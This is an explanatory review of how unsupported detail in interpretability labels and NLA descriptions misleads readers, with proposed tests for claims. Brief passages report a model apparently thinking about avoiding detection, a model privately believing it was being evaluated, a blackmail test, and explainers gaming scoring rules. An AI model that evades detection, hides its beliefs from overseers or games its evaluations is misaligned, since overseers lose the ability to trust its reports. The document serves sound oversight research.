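### The conjunction fallacy

Detail may persuade people partly because it makes a description better match what they expect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a fictional, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it, a mistake called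 the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the match. When another 88 students ranked statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% placed "feminist bank teller" between "feminist" and "bank teller". In the main study, average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98.

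The researchers tried several ways of making the logic more obvious. When they reworded the first option to make clear that it covered feminist and non-feminist bank tellers alike, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered students a choice of $10 bets, 56% of 60 chose the worse bet, on the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped more, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

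Knowing the subject did not prevent the error. The researchers gave 103 physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. In direct comparisons like this one, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis with no other symptoms, 60 said they had not.

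Later work found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The fallacy is much less common when people are asked how many individuals fit each description. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment with small rewards for correct answers, and significantly fewer people made the mistake. The proportion fell sharply when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three rather than two. A team of auditors discussing a finding may therefore be less vulnerable to the fallacy than one person reading alone.

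The invented details in NLA descriptions often fit the subject, as feminism fits Linda. The description that named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" was about a text on Korean history, and a reader would expect such a text to mention the Joseon annals. The title makes the description more convincing, but adding it can only lower the probability that the whole description is true. Readers don't usually see a shorter version to compare, but this may not matter, because Tversky and Kahneman got much the same rankings when they showed the two statements about Linda to different people.

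A specific category can also be easier to picture than a general one. The researchers asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Someone who checks a label by thinking of examples may likewise find them more easily for a detailed label, and so overestimate how much of the unit's activity it covers.

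### Precise answers that are wrong

Readers sometimes prefer a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, about the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told participants that the correct number was 159, yet about 90% preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300", although only the wider range included 159.

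The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy relative to how precise an estimate claims to be:

relative error = (true value − midpoint of the range) ÷ width of the range

This measure is (159 − 145) ÷ 10, or 1.4, for "140–150" and (159 − 175) ÷ 250, or about −0.06, for "50–300". The narrow range is more than twenty times worse on this measure, so participants must have given a lot of weight to how informative it was.

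Choosing the narrow range was reasonable in a way, since it was only nine countries off and the wide one was almost useless. Details in labels are often not close to the truth in this sense. When an NLA named the performer Di'Jonn Grizzell as Kristopher Ellis, the wrong name was no more useful than no name to someone searching for the performer. A wrong Korean king at least indicates the right country. Treating a wrong answer as a near miss makes more sense for numbers than for names.

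People who produce estimates also favour precision. In the 1997 study, 43 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, by giving a range they were 95% sure contained the answer. Their ranges contained it only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people favour precision partly because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but may find out only later whether it was accurate. Similarly, a reader sees a label's detail immediately but needs a separate test to find out whether it is correct.

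Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, even though they were free to give a vaguer one. They could avoid this when they were allowed to answer "don't know". The prompt for an NLA's warm start didn't give Claude that option, so the verbalizer had few examples of descriptions with little content.

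### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail can make an explanation more satisfying without adding anything to it. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues had people rate explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe this study and two of their own in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

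One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the result. Some participants saw one of these explanations with an added sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe that explained nothing more.

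Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower with neuroscience added.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Väth and colleagues used the example above with 887 students in a university course over more than a decade. Each student rated one explanation from −2 to 2.

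| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

In the class, the irrelevant sentence made the good explanation less popular and hardly helped the bad one. However, the class used only one of the original 18 findings. The online study used all 18 with 430 participants, and its ratings varied a great deal from one finding to another. In that study, the neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people found a mild effect among non-experts.

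Brain images seem to persuade readers less than neuroscience text does. In *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, Farah and Hook (2013) found little evidence that images are unusually persuasive. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) describes an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings of explanations, but adding an image had no further effect.

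Väth and colleagues cite several studies which found that length doesn't explain the effect either, so it may be separate from the effect of length on confidence. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews other features that make explanations more appealing, including more causes, greater length and a name for the phenomenon that adds no information.

Interpretability labels can also include uninformative wording. One label for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature began "This feature in a sparse autoencoder detects patterns of", which is accurate but gives no information about this particular feature. If the psychology results carry over, such wording should impress newcomers more than interpretability researchers.

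Expertise helped less in telling a real explanation from a restatement. In the online study, real explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the gap was not significantly wider among experts. Some people with years of academic experience in neuroscience or a related field rated the restatements 2 or 3.

### Readers who can see the evidence

Most people in these experiments had no good way to check what they read. Participants in the trivia study were told not to look up the answers. A researcher using Neuronpedia, by contrast, sees each label next to text that activates the feature, and can notice that a label about buffers doesn't cover "Buffy".

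The examples don't help with labels that are too broad or with claims about a unit's purpose. Seeing a label fit ten snippets might even make a reader too confident in the parts that the snippets don't test.

Some studies of labels involve human readers, but they did not test whether added detail makes readers overconfident. Paulo and colleagues had people rate labels against snippets to measure the labels' quality, and the experts in *DECODE* used a tool designed to find faulty labels. To test for overconfidence, researchers could show people labels of different lengths but equal accuracy, with and without the activating examples, and ask them to predict the unit's activity on new text. The effect of length on confidence may be much smaller among experts who can see the examples.

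Readers of NLA descriptions can check names and quotations against the source text, but they may have to judge claims about what the model was thinking by how convincing the description sounds.

Readers' existing beliefs could also affect their judgment. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. People rated the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs, and rated the same study poorly when it didn't. An auditor who already suspects that a model recognises tests might similarly be too quick to accept a label that matches this suspicion.

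Fluency is also an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers later compared these explanations with ones for real choices and found few systematic differences in the language. They could tell which explanations were false only because they had a record of the original choices, and auditors have no such record of a model's beliefs.

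### Language models as readers

Language models also read labels, usually as scorers. A scorer doesn't have to decide whether a label is convincing, so extra length can affect the score only by changing the scorer's predictions. Extra length may make those predictions worse, as it perhaps did for the detailed human labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment.

In other studies, a language model judge rates a label or picks the better of two. This is closer to what the human participants did, and a preference for longer labels could directly affect the result. The warning about vague words in *SAEVerbalizer*'s grading instructions should discourage empty labels, but it could also lead the judge to favour a label with an unsupported qualifier over a plainer one if the qualifier happens to fit the examples.

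Ten language models compared descriptions from the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA and favoured those produced after the fact-checking training. But those descriptions were also more accurate about names and numbers, so this result doesn't show whether the judges prefer longer descriptions.

A direct test would be to give the judge two labels with the same claims, one of them padded. Human readers don't always favor padding. Those in Kapur and colleagues' experiment preferred informative descriptions to padded ones, but they could see the photograph.

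### From activations to "thoughts"

Many people will learn about NLA descriptions from announcements and news stories and never see the activations or the source text. Anthropic subtitled its announcement of the method "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In it, Anthropic says that activations encode Claude's thoughts, much as neural activity encodes human thoughts, and that the method "does speak for itself—literally". Anthropic also says that NLAs "revealed" in one case that a model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

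The same announcement warns that the descriptions can be wrong. It says that invented details are easy to catch by checking the source text, but that errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to verify. It also says that nobody knows which thoughts an activation encodes, so the researchers have to judge a description by how well it reconstructs the activation.

Šekrst and Geld traced how this language spread. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE reported that NLAs convert the thoughts of AI models into language. The day after the announcement, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr ran an article on its English-language site headlined "AI inner monologue exposed". According to Šekrst and Geld, these terms come from the announcement and don't appear in the technical paper.

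The paper is more cautious than the announcement, but it also describes activations in psychological terms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "read as plausible interpretations" and that training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Yet their abstract refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. A journalist could get the idea from either the paper or the announcement that NLAs reveal a model's beliefs.

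Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such coverage would treat a description as testimony and the absence of a suspicious description as evidence that the model is innocent. They also expect people to use the descriptions as evidence that AI systems are conscious. They present no survey of regulators or readers, so we don't know how common these mistakes are. The blackmail test gives some support to the worry about absent descriptions, because a regulator who relied on the NLA descriptions alone would have missed suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had stated openly.

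## How should reviewers penalise unsupported detail?

Reviewers should penalise a label for its false claims rather than its length. They should split it into single claims, test what each one adds, and replace any detail that fails with a more general claim that passes. A word limit would remove some bad detail, but it could also shorten "stop after a negation" to "stop", which is a worse label.

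### Splitting the label

The reviewer first splits the label into claims that can be tested separately. Suppose an explainer combines all the additions from the earlier worked example into the label "stop, quit or end after a negation, in motivational text, used to encourage perseverance". The core is "stop", to which the label adds two alternatives ("quit or end"), two qualifiers ("after a negation" and "in motivational text") and a claim about purpose ("used to encourage perseverance"). Any words left over are padding, and the reviewer can cross them out without running a test.

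Paragraph-length descriptions of a single activation need firmer rules. When Lek and colleagues split natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions into claims, their judge marked each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. It had to quote the exact passage that supported or contradicted a claim, so a reviewer could check its work. The "neither" verdict is useful because a claim with no support in the text may still be true of the activation. For example, "rabbit" was true of the activation before the carrot couplet reached its rhyme. Bazzani and Mossing handle such cases by treating predictions separately. During their accuracy training, the judge compared claims about what came next with four sampled continuations of the text.

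The results depend on how finely the judge splits a description into claims. "Arrests at the Korean court in 1519" could be one claim or three. Lek and colleagues therefore also report the share of a description's tokens that belong to unsupported or contradicted claims. For the NLA they trained on Gemma-3-12B, such claims made up 77.8% of all claims but only 44.2% of the tokens. Either figure is reasonable, but a reviewer comparing two sets of labels should choose one rule for splitting before seeing any scores.

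### Deleting one claim at a time

Next, the reviewer deletes each claim in turn and rescores the label on text the explainer was not given, including hard negatives for that claim. The table shows the results for the combined "stop" label, using the same invented inputs as before. We assume that 40 of the 100 inputs in each group except the unrelated text are motivational, and that two of the five active inputs without a negation are among them.

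| Claim deleted | Inputs that fit | Active among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 36 | 0.450 | 0.379 | 0.411 |
| "Used to encourage perseverance" | 80 | 36 | 0.450 | 0.379 | 0.411 |
| "Quit or end" | 40 | 36 | 0.900 | 0.379 | 0.533 |
| "In motivational text" | 200 | 90 | 0.450 | 0.947 | 0.610 |
| "After a negation" | 120 | 38 | 0.317 | 0.400 | 0.353 |

Deleting "in motivational text" helps most, so the reviewer deletes it first and repeats the test on what remains. Deleting "quit or end" then raises F1 from 0.610 to 0.923, but also deleting "after a negation" would lower it to 0.644. The remaining label is "stop after a negation, used to encourage perseverance", and its claim about purpose is still untested.

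Reviewers should delete only one claim per round, because claims can overlap. If a label said "after a negation, following 'don't' or 'can't'", and the test contained no other negations, deleting either qualifier alone would change nothing. A reviewer who decided both were useless and removed them together would reduce the label to "stop" again.

A simple rule is to keep a qualifier only if it raises precision by more than it lowers recall. In the "stop" example, "after a negation" passes because it raises precision by 0.425 and lowers recall by 0.053, while "in motivational text" fails. The rule can give a different result from F1 when precision and recall are far apart. If a qualifier moves precision from 0.2 to 0.5 and recall from 0.9 to 0.55, it fails the rule, though F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.52. F1 seems the better guide there, since improving precision matters more when a label is wrong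 four times out of five.

If a qualifier improves precision by only a few points on 40 inputs, the reviewer should ask for more inputs or delete the qualifier. For example, the precision of 0.90 for motivational "stop" comes from 36 active inputs out of 40, and with a sample that size the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.96.

### Claims about causes

The activity test can't show whether the unit is "used to encourage perseverance", so the reviewer should ask for an experiment that changes the unit. The researchers could raise its value while the model continues neutral sentences, then have a judge count the encouraging continuations without knowing which came from the altered model. For comparison, they would also need to make a change of the same size in another direction, since any large enough disturbance may alter the output.

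For a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the way they make the change matters too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves everything else in the activation alone. For a single feature it is

new activation = x + (f′ − f)d

where x is the original activation, f is the feature's value, f′ is its new value and d is its direction. Some researchers instead replace x with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and the loss could change the output by itself.

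Lamsiyah and colleagues count a change in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence for a mechanism, and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. They don't rate a successful edit alone any higher because Makelov and colleagues describe one that changed a model's answer through a normally dormant pathway, and so didn't show how the model ordinarily reaches its answer. Failed edits can also mislead, because removing a part of the network that the model uses may have no effect if another part does the same job.

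If the experiment succeeds, the label should state what the researchers observed, which is that raising the unit makes the model's text more encouraging. If nobody has run the experiment, the reviewer should strike the claim.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks and trained an SAE on the model's activations. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. In several of those failures, the arm had stalled beside a coffee pot. This does not show that the feature causes failure, because the researchers did not alter any features. They advise reading the features as markers of success or failure instead of causes.

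### Falling back on a more general claim

When a detail fails, the reviewer should look for a broader claim that the same evidence supports. For example, one NLA gave Di'Jonn Grizzell's real name as Kristopher Ellis. The name was wrong, but the text was giving someone's real name, so the reviewer can keep that broader claim and drop the name. If the broader claim also fails, the reviewer can try an even broader one, and delete the claim once nothing informative is left.

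Falling back to a more general description is safer for descriptions of one activation than for labels of units. If a text mentions a particular Korean king, it also mentions a Korean king. But a more general label implies that the unit should be active on more text, and some of those new predictions may be wrong. The general label therefore needs the same test as the original.

Sometimes the correction is a narrower claim. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the token with the highest activation was always "forever". The right label is shorter and more specific, but deleting one or two of the three adjectives would not have produced it.

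### A price for false claims

Testing gives an estimate of how often each kind of claim is true. It doesn't show how accurate a claim must be to deserve a place in the label, because that depends on the harm a false one would do. A simple penalty makes this choice explicit. Suppose a claim earns v points if it is true and loses c points if it is false. If its probability of being true is p, its expected value is

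pv − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is greater than c ÷ (v + c). Leaving the claim out scores zero, so an explainer should include it only when p is above that threshold.

For example, a reviewer might give 1 point for a true claim about a text's theme and 3 points for a true detail, such as a correct quotation. In NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of the theme claims and 24% of the details.

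| Cost of a false claim (c) | Expected value of a theme claim | Expected value of a detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.46 | +0.34 |
| 1 | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.80 |

Details are worth including only when c is below about 0.95, and themes only when it is below about 1.78. The descriptions should therefore include both at c = 0.5, only themes at c = 1, and be blank at c = 2. The accuracy figures are the same in every row, so these differences come only from the choice of c.

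A reviewer should therefore ask what the labels are for. A false detail does little harm in a Neuronpedia search, but in an audit it could lead investigators to look for a fault that doesn't exist. True claims also vary in value, and the clue about the Russian-speaking user was probably worth far more than 3 points.

The 24% is also an average, and some details have better evidence than others. With v = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 25%, so a detail that recurs at several nearby tokens could easily pass. Raising c to 2 raises the threshold to 40%. A reviewer can estimate p separately for different groups of details, such as recurring names and names that appear once, by checking a sample from each.

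Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy training is the closest real example of such a penalty. Their judge gives almost nothing for true but empty statements such as "this is a text about a topic". According to its instructions, a short description with no errors "beats a rich one with errors". If s is the judge's score from 1 to 9, the training reward changes by

β(s − 5) ÷ 4

A description that scores 5 is neither rewarded nor penalised for accuracy. The weight β sets how much accuracy counts relative to reconstruction and, like c, reflects a judgement about what matters. The researchers chose β so that the accuracy term would account for about half of the variation in the reward.

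The rule does not penalise a few uncheckable claims, such as remarks about the model's inner state, but a description that contains little else should score badly. The scale's lowest mark covers descriptions that are mostly "invented, wrong, or uncheckable", which partly prevents the rule from encouraging descriptions full of such remarks.

### Charging for length

Another approach is to subtract something for every added word and see whether the label's accuracy makes up for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take this idea from the philosophy of science and apply it to research on neural networks. They call an explanation "hard to vary", a term from the physicist David Deutsch, if no small edit would improve

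log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the data. Complexity can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.

The "stop" labels show how this works. Suppose each word costs 10 bits, which is about what it takes to pick one word from a list of 1,000. For accuracy, count the bits someone would still need, after reading the label, to know which of the 400 inputs activate the unit. If a share q of a group of n inputs is active, that group needs

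−n[q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

The calculation uses the actual share of inputs that are active, computed separately for inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't. A lower total is better.

| Label | Bits for the words | Bits still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| "Stop after a negation" | 40 | 84 | 124 |
| "Stop after a negation, in motivational text" | 70 | 250 | 320 |
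| "Stop, quit or end after a negation" | 70 | 232 | 302 |
| "Stop after a negation, used to encourage perseverance" | 80 | 84 | 164 |

The best label is again "stop after a negation". Encoding the data without a label takes 316 bits, so the label about motivational text is slightly worse than none. Unlike F1, this method also penalises padding and untested claims about purpose, since they add words without improving the predictions. It would also remove a true claim about purpose, because the data record only when the unit is active. Such a claim could stay only if the data included results from an experiment on the unit.

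The penalty per word is as arbitrary as c. In this test, "after a negation" adds a penalty of 30 bits and saves 116. With only 40 inputs in the same proportions, it would save less than 12 bits, and "stop" would rank higher. A reviewer who uses this method should check that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact penalty or on a small test set.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an interpretability explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal chain, so brevity alone is not sufficient. They also value explanations that rule out more possibilities. They note that simplicity has several definitions, such as the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, and that these definitions can rank explanations differently.

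A charge for length without the accuracy term would simply reward vagueness, and "text" would beat almost any other label. The best protection is to add a test that vague labels can't pass. Lek and colleagues use pairs of similar sources that differ in one respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answers a question about the first source, such as who lent the book, once from its own description and once from the other source's description. The score is

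log(probability of the right answer with the right description ÷ probability with the other one)

A description saying only that someone lent a book scores zero. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with one description and 0.3 with the other, the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. In Lek and colleagues' experiments, average scores rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates, and the share of unsupported claims rose too. Reviewers need separate measures of false claims and useful information, because neither measure would have revealed both changes.

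### Labels that also fit other units

A label can pass all of these tests and still fail to identify its unit. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The 722 human-annotated features in that study share 235 distinct labels. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and a label supplies 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

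The robot study gives an example of how this affects scores. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing as each feature's activity rose. A judge then used the description alone to pick out new video clips in which the feature was active. One description, of the robot placing a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy and letting go, scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. But when the judge used another feature's description for the same clips, the score was still 0.92. Rogers and colleagues call the description accurate but not specific, because other features active during the same task have similar descriptions.

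A reviewer who saw only the 0.97 would probably approve the label. The fair conclusion is that the label identifies a stage of the task but may carry little information specific to this feature. Even that is uncertain, because each feature had only about two dozen clips and a single score could be off by roughly 0.2 either way. For a second feature in the book task, active as the robot lifted and carried the book, the right description scored 0.88 and the substitute 0.23. For a third, in a different task, the right description scored 0.42 and the substitute 0.95.

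More detail might be the solution here, provided it is true. McCann's discrimination score would show whether it helps, because it tests the label against the eight features with the most similar activity, using four pairs of texts for each. But some features may be near-duplicates. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once in the annotations, 60 appear in more than one layer, and McCann accepts that a model may represent the same concept in several places. No accurate description of the activating text would distinguish two such features. An explainer pushed to make every label unique would have to invent a difference, so reviewers should apply the same deletion test to distinguishing details as to any others.

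### Rubrics and reporting rules

Many papers use a language model to grade their labels, and the grading instructions determine what kind of detail is accepted. *SAEVerbalizer* has its judge rate specificity from 1 to 5. A precise, nearly complete account gets 5, and labels such as "words with subsequent context" get at most 2. The judge also counts how many activating examples fit the label. The strictest test sets include only labels that score 5 for specificity and fit at least seven of eight examples, and the judge must also find a clear pattern shared by the examples.

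This rubric removes vague labels well. It also makes the judge check the active token closely, so that a feature active on the digit before a closing bracket doesn't pass as a "closing parenthesis" feature. But *SAEVerbalizer* gives the judge only activating examples, which can't reveal an unnecessary qualifier. Reviewers should therefore use the rubric as a first filter and then delete claims as described above.

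A reviewer also needs to know how the authors produced their scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a minimum reporting checklist with five items:

- the collection of text, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the authors chose them
- the number of independent draws of examples
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of how stable the scores are

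For the last item, the paper suggests repeating the evaluation with new draws of examples. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top-scoring features from different draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. None of the four scores in the study reached 0.5 when the researchers redrew the examples, so a reviewer applying the threshold strictly would reject most rankings of individual features. Deletion tests are less sensitive to the choice of examples because they compare two versions of a label on the same ones, but repeating a test on a second draw is still useful for checking whether the same claims fail.

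The checklist is useful, but its five items concern the evaluation as a whole and don't reveal much about unsupported detail. Reviewers should also ask for the scorer's name, the source of the hard negatives, the length limit in the explainer's instructions, and the share of claims that survived deletion. Chen would add a comparison with simple rules that don't use the label, and would count a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best such rule's score on the same items and a shuffled label's score does not.

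### Keeping untested hypotheses

A strict penalty could suppress useful guesses. For example, a reviewer might have crossed out the claim about the Russian-speaking user because it was unconfirmed at first.

It is best to move unsupported claims out of the label rather than delete them. The label should contain the claims that passed, and a separate list can hold the explainer's unconfirmed claims, each with the test that would settle it. "Active on 'stop' after a negation" belongs in the label, and "may encourage perseverance; try raising the unit on neutral text" belongs in the list. Rogers and colleagues take a similar position on their robot descriptions. They consider their method validated overall because the average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for substituted descriptions, but they treat each individual description as a hypothesis.

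The separation must be visible to readers. A clear warning probably helps, judging by Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but one in a paper's appendix won't help someone who finds the label through a search.

### Explainers that learn the rule

Explainers can exploit any fixed rule. McCann cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target, and expects explainers trained on detection scores to drift towards generic labels. Penalising false claims has the same weakness. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, their descriptions became vague and hedged. An explainer could also merge two claims into one so that a single verdict covers both.

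Dingeto audited one test of this kind, the reconstruction test for NLAs, and concluded that training explainers to pass it leads to collapse or gaming instead of faithfulness. Dingeto proposes changing the model under study so that chosen information becomes easier to read from its activations. In small artificial settings, this let an auditor recover 100% of that information, up from 37%. But the method covers only information chosen in advance, and it requires altering the model, which a reviewer of somebody else's labels can't do.

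Gaming is less of a problem when the rule is used only for review. The reviewer can build hard negatives from the wording of the finished label and keep them private, so the explainer can't tailor the label to them. If developers want to use the penalty in training, Bazzani and Mossing's experience suggests applying it briefly at the end and tracking vagueness separately. A different judge should do the final check, because a model may learn the habits of the judge used to train it.

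### The cost of testing

Testing every claim in every label would be expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that grading a million labels once costs nearly $6,000. If each label has four removable claims, it needs at least five gradings, which brings the total to almost $30,000, not including the cost of writing hard negatives.

Reviewers don't need to test a million labels, though, because a random sample gives a usable estimate. If 24 of 100 sampled details are true, the share of true details in the whole set is probably between about 17% and 33%. At the same prices, grading 200 labels five times would cost about $6. McCann's comparison with neighbouring features, at about 32 times the price of one grading, would cost about $40 for the same labels. Most of the expense would be the time spent preparing good hard negatives.

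Reviewers can also save effort by first checking whether the unit has any pattern to describe. *SAEVerbalizer* inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one SAE and found no coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label and 22 did not. In a set like this, a reviewer could set aside more than three-quarters of the labels before testing any qualifiers. For the rest, the reviewer could sensibly start with details that appear in only one of several explainers' labels.

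Any claim that supports a paper's main conclusion needs its own test, whatever the sample shows. If a paper proposes steering a model with one feature, or cites one description as evidence that a model recognised a test, the average accuracy of the other labels isn't enough.
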